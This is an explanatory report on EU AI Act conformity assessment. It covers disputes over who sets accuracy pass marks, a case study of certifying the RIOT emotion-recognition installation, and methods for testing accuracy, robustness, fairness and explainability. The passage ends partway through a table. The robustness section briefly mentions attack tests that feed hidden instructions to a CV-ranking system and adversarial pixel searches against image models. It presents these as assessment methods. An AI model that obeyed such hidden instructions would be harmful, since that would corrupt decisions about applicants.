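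Guidance would be quicker to produce, but it would not create a presumption of conformity. For pass marks, that might be an advantage, because authorities could still reject a limit that is too generous. The Commission could publish typical error rates for hiring systems and explain which harms a provider must consider. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which gives it a starting point.

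### Authorities and courts

An authority can challenge the provider's limit only after the system is on the market. Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the authority finds that the CV-ranking system misplaces 12% of qualified applicants, which is within the provider's limit of 15%. The authority can still argue that 15% was not an appropriate limit for hiring. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, though, the authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

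Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a compliant system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk. A provider should therefore treat a pass mark as a minimum, particularly if it chose the mark itself.

Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, governments and the European Parliament can also object that it doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

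Courts make the final decision. A provider can contest an authority's order before a national court, which can ask the EU's Court of Justice what "appropriate" means. The Court can also interpret the standards, because its 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction* treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. But the requirements for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, and such cases take years, so there probably won't be a binding answer before about 2030. Even then, the Court is more likely to explain how to judge a limit than to set one.

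### The dispute over private standards bodies

Critics argue that elected institutions should make choices like these. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traces the problem to legislators who left the details to standard-setting organisations. The group later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards.

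*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* adds the objection that the EU has long used harmonised standards and CE marks for product safety, but never before to attest that a product respects fundamental rights. An engineer can test how much weight a ladder holds, but how many qualified applicants a company's hiring system may overlook is partly a question of fairness, and people who understand the system equally well can disagree about it.

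The Ada Lovelace Institute also notes that the EU's general approach to product law assumes that political decisions stay with the EU institutions and that standards bodies make only "purely technical" ones. It proposes that the Commission use common specifications for the safety and rights questions that standards don't capture. A new benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers poorly.

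The standards bodies reply that they work by consensus and give academia, industry, smaller companies and representatives of society a voice. Some evidence supports this. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and expects it to strengthen consumer protection. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also funds some of this participation, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for standards work of all kinds.

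The European Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cites a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members. The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission concedes that the only affiliation it can see there for each expert is the national body that appointed them. A headcount also doesn't measure who has time to draft the text, and the Commission notes that civil society groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

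Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including publishing experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings. The Commission objects that its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and that such a rule would shut out the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument against excluding those companies, but not for keeping their experts' names secret. For example, an engineer from a hiring software company could help draft the accuracy standard and still disclose their employer.

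In March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, in a case brought by two non-profit organisations (Euronews, 2024). The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards that the Official Journal has cited. In its view, drafts and minutes are not yet law, and releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. On this reading, the public gains a right to see a standard only when providers can already rely on it. People can comment on a draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but the draft doesn't show which limits the committee considered and rejected, or who opposed them.

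In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called these concerns significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. She also pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

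On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public on 27 November. The suggestions are not binding.

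More transparency would help outsiders see who argued for a weak limit, but it would not give the committee a mandate to decide how many missed emergency calls are acceptable. Standards bodies are well placed to specify how to measure an error rate and how large the sample must be. For uses where errors can kill people or exclude them from work, the Commission should set the outer limits after a public consultation and let providers choose stricter ones.

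### What the extra time is worth

The 2026 amendments did not take up this question. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only bought the EU time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Corporate Europe Observatory worries that industry will weaken the demands. Without pass marks, it is hard to say which is right, because the same wording could support a limit of 2% or 15%.

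The amendments changed which products count as high-risk and what suppliers must disclose, so "cosmetic" is too harsh a description of them as a whole. The criticism is right about pass marks, because "appropriate" still has no numerical threshold.

The delay still has some value. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* summarises a study that drew on interviews with 23 European AI providers and estimated that a company realistically needs 6 to 12 months to implement a single standard. The study counted about 35 relevant standards, though some were only partly relevant. By that estimate, a provider of a hiring system would need the accuracy standard by June 2027 at the latest to be ready for December. A provider that starts testing before the standard arrives will have to choose its own limit.

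## What happened when a framework was applied to an actual system?

The CV-ranking system used as an example so far is invented. One of the fullest public accounts of a real assessment comes from three researchers in Graz, Austria, who twice applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to software that recognises emotions from faces. The software failed in 2025. The researchers then rebuilt it themselves and concluded in January 2026 that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

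### The first attempt

The software is part of RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A viewer stands in front of a screen showing a riot while a webcam records their face. According to Thoughtworks, the software company that developed the installation with Palmer, the story branches depending on whether the viewer's dominant emotion appears to be fear, anger or calm. A small neural network from EmoPy, an open-source tool, recognises these emotions.

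Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues*, chose RIOT because its code is public, its documentation looked good, and emotion recognition is a high-risk use under the Act. They also needed a complete application because the catalogue covers purpose, users and surroundings, which a neural network on its own does not have. But nobody maintained EmoPy any more. Its lead developer answered questions, but some details had become unclear over the years, and there was no team to fix any problems found in the assessment.

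The researchers therefore filled some gaps with assumptions, which they describe in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, their longer account of the same attempt. The developers had not disclosed which trained model RIOT used or which emotions it distinguished, so the researchers assumed a standard EmoPy network and four emotions: anger, fear, calm and surprise. Thoughtworks mentions only three, so the assessed system may differ from the one visitors saw. In a real assessment, a provider that couldn't identify its own model would fail at this point.

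Next, they rated how much protection each of the catalogue's six dimensions needed. They rated fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control as medium, and transparency and safety as low. They then assessed only reliability and fairness.

For reliability, the researchers found that the system performed well enough for its purpose and could be certifiable with better documentation and robustness testing. For fairness, they found it not certifiable, because its makers had not analysed possible biases, defined the groups at risk or chosen any metrics. The researchers didn't calculate any fairness metrics either, so it is unknown whether the system was fair, and "could not be determined" would have been a more accurate verdict than "not certifiable".

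The assessors found the catalogue thorough but slow to work through, with some nearly identical questions. It relies on documents and does not require the assessor to examine the code. This helps a company protect its trade secrets, but the favourable view of EmoPy's reliability therefore rested largely on results its own developers had published.

### The rebuilt system

For the second attempt, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the network so that they could change it. They tried to match EmoPy's published design and results, and used this copy as their baseline. They report about 1,700 trainable parameters for the copy, while their earlier paper lists 15,640 for the original. One figure may be a miscount, but if both are right, the copy was a much smaller network. Autischer and colleagues accept that the two may behave differently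 in some cases, but argue that this doesn't matter for studying the certification process. Any such differences would still make the results a less reliable guide to how much the original system could have improved.

The baseline's training images came without information about the people in them, so the researchers labelled them using FairFace, which estimates race, gender and age from a photograph. Most of the faces were white and from the middle age groups, and the split between men and women was fairly even.

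They then made the network much larger, with over 300,000 parameters, and added a third set of photographs. The new collection had 23,630 images, which grew to 259,930 when they added ten altered copies of each. Some copies were darker or blurred, and others had bars and rectangles over part of the face to imitate hair and head coverings. They also halved the number of calm faces and gave rarer emotions more weight in training.

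| Measure | Baseline | Improved model | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four emotions | 53.88% | 68.19% | At least 60% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% | None |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 | None |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 points | "Acceptable", with no figure |
| Largest accuracy gap by race | Not measured | 7.85 points | "Acceptable", with no figure |
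| Accuracy for people over 70 | Not measured | 45.61% | None |
| Accuracy on blurred images | Not measured | 54.89% | None |

Accuracy rose by 14 points, but the baseline and the improved model were measured on different images. The baseline was scored on validation images from two collections, and the improved model on test images from a mix that includes the third collection and has fewer calm faces. The baseline scored 51.29% on one of its collections and 60.80% on the other, so the choice of images alone can shift accuracy by almost ten points. Running the baseline on the new test images would show how much of the gain came from the better model.

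None of the photographs came from the RIOT installation. Visitors there watch a violent film in an exhibition space, so their faces may look quite different from those in a general collection. An assessor following TÜV Austria's approach would have started by drawing a random sample of visitors.

The tests with covered faces have a similar weakness. The model scored above 66% on them, but it had trained on faces covered by the same kinds of bars and rectangles. The researchers would need photographs of women wearing hijabs to find out how well the model works for them.

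### Confidence, entropy and calibration

For each face, the network produces four probabilities that add up to 100%, one for each emotion. Its confidence is the largest of the four. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads the probabilities:

- entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy ranges from zero, when one emotion gets 100%, to ln 4 ≈ 1.386, when each of the four emotions gets 25%. The baseline's entropy of 1.38 was almost at the maximum, and its confidence of 27% was barely above 25%. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the model was not dependable, and this is their main example of a fault that was not apparent from the documents but was found by testing.

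But the baseline gave the right answer 54% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would. It must have distinguished the emotions better than its probabilities suggest. The training method may explain the difference. The researchers trained the baseline with a cosine loss, which rewards the right proportions between the four outputs and ignores their size. Outputs of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 therefore count as a perfect answer for an angry face, just as 1, 0, 0 and 0 would. Suppose the researchers then turned the outputs into probabilities with the usual formula, called softmax:

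- probability of anger = e^0.1 / (e^0.1 + 3) ≈ 1.105 / 4.105 ≈ 27%

The other three emotions would get about 24% each, and the entropy would be about 1.385. A network that identified the correct emotion every time could therefore produce the same figures that worried the researchers. Multiplying every output by ten before the conversion would raise the confidence to about 48% without changing any answers. This explanation is an inference, but anyone with the model could check it in a few minutes.

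Low confidence would also have made little difference to visitors. RIOT selects scenes by the dominant emotion, so a face that scores 27% for anger leads to the same scene as one that scores 90%. Confidence would matter if, for example, the installation ignored faces it could not classify clearly.

The improved model's entropy of 0.53 is equal to that of a prediction giving one emotion 78% and another 22%. Autischer and colleagues treat this entropy and the model's higher confidence as evidence of better reliability. The model is certainly more decisive, but a network that answered "anger" with 100% confidence for every face would have an entropy of zero and still misclassify every face that wasn't angry.

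A model's confidence is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. The baseline was underconfident, with confidence 27 points below its accuracy. The improved model's confidence was about 10 points above its accuracy, which suggests overconfidence. Judging by its probabilities, it would identify 787 of 1,000 faces correctly, but at its measured accuracy it would get 682.

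This comparison holds only if both averages cover the same images, which isn't certain. The model's average confidence is almost identical to its accuracy on its training images, 78.75%, so the researchers may have averaged confidence over those images. Or the model may be as confident about new faces as about the ones it trained on, a common form of overconfidence. The confidence average might also cover only correct answers, since the paper describes the baseline's 27% as its confidence "even for correct predictions". The average for all faces would then probably be lower, and the gap smaller.

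Even if the averages matched, the model could be badly calibrated. Suppose it had 90% confidence for 500 faces and got 70% of them right, and had 46% confidence for another 500 and got 66% right. Average confidence and average accuracy would both be 68%, but confidence would be off by 20 points in each group. An assessor should therefore group the answers by confidence, compare confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and here it is 20 points. A limit on this error would be a better pass mark than requiring high confidence or low entropy.

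### Where the 60% pass mark came from

The paper gives no reason for its minimum accuracy of 60%. The catalogue leaves such targets to the developer, and here the same three people developed the model, applied the target and reached the verdict. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would provide additional validation.

It is also unclear when the researchers set the 60% limit. In the first attempt, they judged the original system's performance good enough, and the second paper calls the baseline's accuracy of about 54% acceptable, although that is below the limit. They therefore seem to have set the limit after the first attempt. If they chose it after seeing the 68.19% result, passing it would mean very little. This is why Article 9 requires providers to set thresholds before testing.

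For an art installation, 60% may be a reasonable limit. It allows the model to be wrong about two faces in five, but the worst likely result is a scene that doesn't suit the viewer's mood. A company using the same model to detect distress in hospital patients would need a much stricter limit. The paper would be more convincing if it had made this argument and derived the figure from it.

For fairness, the researchers accepted the gaps in accuracy between racial groups without giving any limit. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for Black people. The 7.85-point gap between white and Black people means the model was wrong about Black people roughly a quarter more often than about white people.

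Two results were below 60%, so the verdict depends on whether the limit applies only to the overall average or also to each group and condition. The researchers accepted the 54.89% on blurred images because the organisers can control the camera. This is sensible if the instructions for use tell the organisers to do so.

Accuracy for people over 70 was 45.61%, more than 22 points below that for every other age group. The final assessment still describes the demographic gaps as within acceptable bounds "across all tested categories". The researchers did not close the gap because they couldn't find more photographs of older people, and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that anyone using the model elsewhere would have to fix the problem before certification. It would have been more accurate to say that the model passed for people under 70 and failed for older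 people.

### How certain is the result for older people?

A low score for a small group can be due to chance. The paper's text doesn't give the number of people over 70, but the smallest group that could produce 45.61% is 57 people, with 26 correct answers. The next smallest is 114, with 52 correct. The group size of 57 is inferred from the percentage, and the real number could be larger.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. It has nothing to do with the model's own confidence. If the researchers repeated the test many times with new groups of 57 older people and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy for older people. The simplest calculation starts with the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value:

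- standard error = √(0.456 × 0.544 / 57) ≈ 6.6 points
- margin = 1.96 × 6.6 ≈ 13 points

This gives an interval of about 13 points on either side of 45.61%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 33% to 58%. With 114 people, the interval would be 37% to 55%.

The true accuracy for older people is very uncertain, but even the top of the wider interval is below the 60% pass mark, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the failure. The calculation assumes that each image shows a different person. If the 57 images included several copies of the same photographs, the uncertainty would be greater.

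The gap between women and men could more easily be due to chance. If the test had included 1,100 of each, the 95% interval for the 3.56-point gap would run from slightly below zero to about 7.5 points. The model might then be equally accurate for both, or the real gap might be twice the reported one. An assessor should ask for the size of every group before accepting or rejecting a gap.

The age labels add another uncertainty. FairFace, another AI model, estimated them from the photographs, and it makes mistakes, so a person labelled "over 70" may be younger.

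The researchers published the models, code and test results on GitHub, so others can find the answers to many of these questions. That makes their assessment far easier to check than most certificates.

### Two dimensions out of six

Autischer and colleagues (2026) skipped data protection, and autonomy and control, although they had rated both as medium. They said they lacked time and wanted to understand the process rather than cover everything. The two dimensions they did assess are enough for that purpose, and the paper limits its verdict to them. To certify RIOT, however, the catalogue requires an assessment of every dimension rated medium or high.

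Assessing the missing dimensions could have changed the result. RIOT films visitors' faces, so someone should check what happens to the recordings and whether visitors understand that their expressions steer the film. Fairness and data protection can also conflict. The researchers had to label thousands of faces by race and age before they could measure the gaps between groups. Assessors can't weigh such conflicts in the catalogue's final step if nobody has assessed one side.

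A commercial provider would also face legal limits under Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex added to the Act. It may process sensitive personal data to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner, and keep other parties from accessing them. The last condition protects the people in the dataset, but could make the fairness test harder for an outside assessor to repeat.

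### Whether the provider could have certified itself

The 2026 paper is about self-certification, but emotion recognition belongs to biometrics, the one Annex III area where a provider may not be able to assess its own system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, confirm in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that a provider in this area needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

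Only the quality management standard is in force, so a company selling RIOT's software today as a high-risk system would need a notified body, however well it had completed the Fraunhofer catalogue. The route described in the paper's title is therefore unavailable for now, but it could become available before the requirements start to apply in December 2027 if the remaining standards are ready in time.

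The same problem could affect ordinary consumer products. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines classify AI in smartwatches as high-risk if it detects feelings from data such as heart rate. Some other uses can't be certified at all, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

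### Two other trials

A 2023 competition used a much faster kind of assessment. In *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*, Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024) describe taking part in the University of St. Gallen's Grand Challenge, in which 12 teams assessed four real AI applications against a draft of the Act. Each provider gave a 30-minute presentation, after which the teams could interview them for about 15 minutes. Some providers also supplied brief documents beforehand. The teams wrote about three pages on each application, and a jury of legal experts awarded the winner €100,000.

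Scantamburlo and colleagues worked out each system's risk level, then which requirements applied. They summarised each system on a one-page card. Their sample card, for a delivery robot, lists possible harms, including collisions with people who have reduced mobility, and possible misuses, including transporting illegal goods and surveilling public areas. The card classifies the robot as high-risk because of the EU's machinery law.

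Such a card is a good way to start an assessment, because it shows what an assessor needs to test. But the team worked only from presentations, documents and interviews. A 15-minute interview could have revealed that RIOT's developers had never tested their model on older people, but not that a model would be wrong about more than half of them. The competition's confidentiality agreements also limit what the team can publish about the four applications, so outsiders can't compare its conclusions with how the systems performed.

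The card also shows how quickly a legal classification can become outdated. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to another part of Annex I, so the Act's requirements would now apply to the robot through the machinery rules, even though the robot hasn't changed.

Autischer and colleagues recommend trying the process on a model that a company has deployed. *Context-specific certification of AI systems* (Brogle, Kallina and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot of this kind in the financial industry and proposes third-party certification of individual systems as an interim solution while legislation catches up with the technology.

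The RAI Institute, a certification organisation, describes what appears to be the same pilot at ATB Financial, a Canadian bank. The institute tested its own certification scheme there, with help from the company Fairly AI on controls that needed extra expertise. It reports that the pilot met both its objectives, one of which was to validate the scheme in practice.

ATB was nearly the opposite of RIOT. It had staff who could answer questions and correct problems, and the institute chose it partly because its work on responsible AI was already mature, work the institute had itself supported. A successful pilot under these conditions shows that the scheme is workable for a well-prepared company, but it is weak evidence that the scheme would catch a poor system. To test that, the institute would need to try the scheme on a company it had never advised, ideally one whose system has known faults.

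## How well can accuracy, robustness, fairness and explainability be tested?

Accuracy was the easiest property to measure in the RIOT assessment because every photograph had a label. Robustness and fairness were harder, and the researchers left explainability out. Assessors of other systems will probably find much the same order of difficulty.

### Accuracy

Suppose a test of the emergency-call system includes n life-threatening calls, and the system puts none of them in the slow queue. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the calls are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

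- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A test of 300 calls without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000. The health ministry in the earlier example would accept 0.25%, which requires about 1,200 calls with no failures or 1,900 with one. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete 1,200 calls without a failure only 30% of the time, so a sensible provider would plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

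The arithmetic is uncontroversial, but suitable test cases are hard to get. They have to be independent, and if ten people report each fire, 3,000 calls are closer to 300 independent cases. The reference answers also have to be more reliable than the system. If experts mislabel 1% of the calls, a perfect system would appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000. The assessor would have to recheck every apparent failure, and would still miss any mistakes that the system and the experts share.

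The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. Suppose a share s of real calls is of a kind that the test didn't include. The system could fail on all of them, so the most an assessor can claim is:

- failure rate ≤ s + (1 − s) × 3 / n

Suppose 1% of calls arrive through a new text-message service, but the test covered only voice calls. If 3,000 test calls produce no failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 1.1% rather than 0.1%, because every text-message call might fail. Testing another million voice calls would not bring the bound below 1%.

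A change in the mix of familiar cases is easier to handle. If the system fails on 0.05% of daytime calls and 0.4% of night calls, its overall rate is 0.12% for a service with a fifth of its calls at night and about 0.23% for one with half. Customers can do this calculation themselves if the assessor reports the two rates separately. But the calculation works only for differences that someone recorded, and only while the same words mean the same thing. In an epidemic, for example, "short of breath" may become a much more urgent complaint.

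Follow-up studies would help more than further statistical theory. Researchers could collect the failure rates that providers measured before release, compare them with the rates in use, and publish the differences by type of system. Assessors would then know how much to add to the failure rate measured in testing when a new hospital or employer adopts a system.

### Robustness

In an attack test, the assessor searches for an input that makes the model fail. For the CV-ranking system, they could try a few thousand hidden instructions, layouts and misspellings. For image models, software can automate the search by repeatedly calculating which tiny pixel changes most increase the model's error and applying them.

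A failure found this way proves that the model is not robust. If the search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was poor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems with hidden failures that standard attacks have trouble finding. An assessor who relied on those attacks could declare a model robust when it wasn't.

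Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a proof covers every input in a stated range, not just the inputs someone tested. The verification software starts from the range of each input and calculates the range of values each layer of the network can produce.

These ranges can easily become too wide. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates x + y and x − y, and the next adds the two results. The answer is 2x, which lies between −2 and 2. But a simple method that tracks each range separately gives a range of −2 to 2 for both x + y and x − y, and therefore −4 to 4 for their sum. If the safe limit is 3, the method can't confirm that the network is safe, even though it is.

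Better methods keep track of how the values depend on each other, or split the range into pieces and check each one. Both take much more computing. For ReLU networks, a common type, the problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin add that the memory of graphics processors limits how large a network the software can handle.

In image recognition results reported by Ladner and colleagues, guaranteeing correct answers under larger changes to a photograph came with much lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Developers had trained the networks specifically to make such guarantees easier to prove. One network classified 83.54% of small photographs correctly. For 66.04%, software could also prove that the answer stayed correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The software ran out of time on 6.58%, despite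 having nearly 17 minutes for each image. With a range of 8 steps, a network of the same design classified only 57.19% correctly, and the software could prove the guarantee for 35.49%.

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, but some tasks for the largest one allow only a single pixel to change. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image network from a benchmark whose models have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The limit for proofs today is probably a few million parameters when all the pixels may change, though proofs for larger networks are possible if the allowed range of change is very narrow or the network has few inputs.

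The limit is much lower for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The competition's two image-classification transformers have only about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, because the team that supplied them cut the number of layers and other components to make proofs feasible. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 100,000 times larger.

Text creates a further problem because it has no small range of inputs to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, a proof for all texts up to even a modest length is infeasible unless the texts have some structure that the proof can use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten fragments.

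One way around this is to prove something about a smaller part of the system. In a text benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a language model converts sentences into lists of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them. The researchers rephrase each sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists of numbers, and ask for a proof that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The CV-ranking system could use the same design. But the proof would not cover the language model, and a phrasing that nobody tried could fall outside the box.

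Proofs look more promising for systems that use tabular data. A credit-scoring system with thirty inputs may need only a small network, and its provider could try to prove that a higher income never lowers the score if the other inputs stay the same. Such a proof would be more useful to a loan applicant than a guarantee about pixels is to most users of image software. Several of the competition's benchmarks already include such properties.

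The AI company Anthropic reported in October 2026 that machine-checked proofs for ordinary software have become much cheaper. A provider could use such proofs for the code around its model, where the provider can state exactly what should happen. For example, it could prove that every ranking produces a log entry and that the software never sends a rejection that a recruiter hasn't approved.

AI helps much less with proofs about the model itself. A proof has to start from precise definitions, and nobody has one for "qualified applicant". Proofs about code can also handle one function at a time, whereas a network's answer depends on all its layers together. AI can speed up the writing of proof software for networks too. Over two months, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, but that tool has the same limits on size and range as its competitors.

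For most high-risk systems, assessors will have to rely on attack tests to measure robustness for some time. Deciding which input changes matter needs more research than the mathematics does. Recruiters could agree on a set of rewordings and layouts that should never affect a ranking, and assessors could then test a random sample of them. The 3/n bound would apply to changes drawn from that set, but not to changes an attacker chooses from outside it.

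### Fairness

Researchers have plenty of fairness measures, but some of them conflict. Suppose the CV-ranking system recommends some applicants for interview and rejects the rest. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of applicants who are qualified
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects
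- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends

Any three of them determine the fourth:

- FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. The system correctly recommends a share p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share it wrongly recommends, and dividing that by the unqualified share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

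Suppose half of group A is qualified but only a fifth of group B, and the system has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified (p) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |
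| Recommended overall | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The provider could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% as well, but the system would then recommend 160 unqualified people from that group alongside the 160 qualified ones, and the group's PPV would fall to 50%. When base rates differ, no system that recommends both qualified and unqualified people can equalise all three measures. This may help explain why ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS, since a score can predict reoffending equally well for two groups and still produce more false positives in one of them.

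Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal (2022), in *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods*, give limits for three common measures. Applied to the table, they produce contradictory results:

| Measure | Calculation | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: difference in the share recommended | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | Below 0.2 | Fails |
| Disparate impact: ratio of the shares recommended | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 | Above 0.8 | Fails |
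| Equalised odds: average gap in false and true positive rates | (0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.075 | Below 0.1 | Passes |

The limit of 0.8 comes from US employment law, while the researchers proposed the limit for equalised odds. A provider free to choose a measure after seeing these figures would choose the third.

It is better to choose the fairness measure based on the harm an error would do. In hiring, the main harm is that a qualified person loses an interview, so the false negative rate for each group should come first. For software that flags people as likely criminals, the false positive rate matters more. The provider should choose the main measure in advance and publish results for the others too, so that people who disagree with the choice can see its trade-offs. Researchers also need to check the base rates. If one group looks less qualified only because past employers rejected its members,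 equal error rates would preserve that unfairness.

All these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. McCormack and Bendechache note that the Act requires providers to document accuracy for specific persons or groups. But an employer may have no record of applicants' ethnicity or disability, and guessing from names or photographs tends to understate gaps between groups. Suppose two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, regardless of how the system treats them. Each guessed group is then 80% correct members and 20% members of the other group, so the measured gap is 60% of the real one (0.8 − 0.2), and a real gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 6. If the guesses are worse for people the system also misjudges, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

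An assessor could ask a sample of applicants to state their group, though those who answer may differ from those who don't. The assessor could also send the system pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This test needs no personal data and can reveal direct discrimination, but it would miss a penalty for career breaks that falls mostly on women. Studies comparing guessed group labels with people's own answers in several countries would help assessors correct for the error or know when a guess is too poor to use.

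### Explainability

An explanation can fail because it doesn't match what the model did, or because it is correct but doesn't help the reader.

Explanations are easiest to check on a model simple enough for researchers to know the right explanation. Bhaumik and colleagues trained such a model to predict which people would have insurance claims above $6,000, using their age, body mass index and number of children. The model's coefficients show how much each factor contributes. The researchers compared these coefficients with the output of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input affected a prediction. Both methods got the order and size of the contributions wrong, and occasionally misidentified whether a factor raised or lowered the probability of high claims.

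That is a serious failure on a model with three inputs. However, age and body mass index were strongly correlated in the data, which makes it hard for any method to determine how much each contributed. The study also used a single dataset of 1,338 people. Its results show that assessors should check these methods before trusting them, but not how often the methods fail in general.

For large networks, nobody has a list of correct coefficients to compare against. An explanation that fits one CV may also fail for a nearly identical one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about a model's internal workings holds for all inputs close to a given one. It demonstrates a practical use, deciding which parts of a network to remove, on a network with only 1,218 parameters, and leaves open whether the benefit carries over to real models. Assessors of larger systems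 can still run a simpler check. If the explanation for an applicant's low ranking is missing experience, they can add that experience to the CV and see whether the ranking improves.

The closest evidence here on whether explanations help people concerns explanations of test results, not of individual decisions. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard at the French bank BNP Paribas for staff who review language models. Ten participants each answered six questions using raw result files and six similar ones using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

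The dashboard also made it harder to see how little evidence there was. Seven of the ten could count how many benchmarks had run when they used the raw files, but only three could with the dashboard, which groups the results by requirement. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement with the dashboard. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff for whom the bank built the tool.

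For hiring, the human oversight test described earlier could show more directly whether explanations help reviewers catch errors. The assessor would plant errors in the rankings, then show explanations to one group of reviewers and none to a second. If explanations raised the share of errors caught from 30% to 45%, the study would need about 160 planted errors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A third group should see other applicants' explanations. If this group caught as many errors as the group with the correct explanations, the explanations would be making reviewers more careful without telling them anything useful about the ranking.

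### COMPL-AI and the validity of benchmarks

Many providers will build high-risk systems on general-purpose language models and may want to rely on the models' benchmark scores. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first comprehensive attempt to connect such scores to the Act. It translated the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models into 18 technical requirements, linked 12 of these to benchmarks, and tested 12 models, with every score between 0 and 1.

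| Requirement | What the suite measures | Scores |
|---|---|---|
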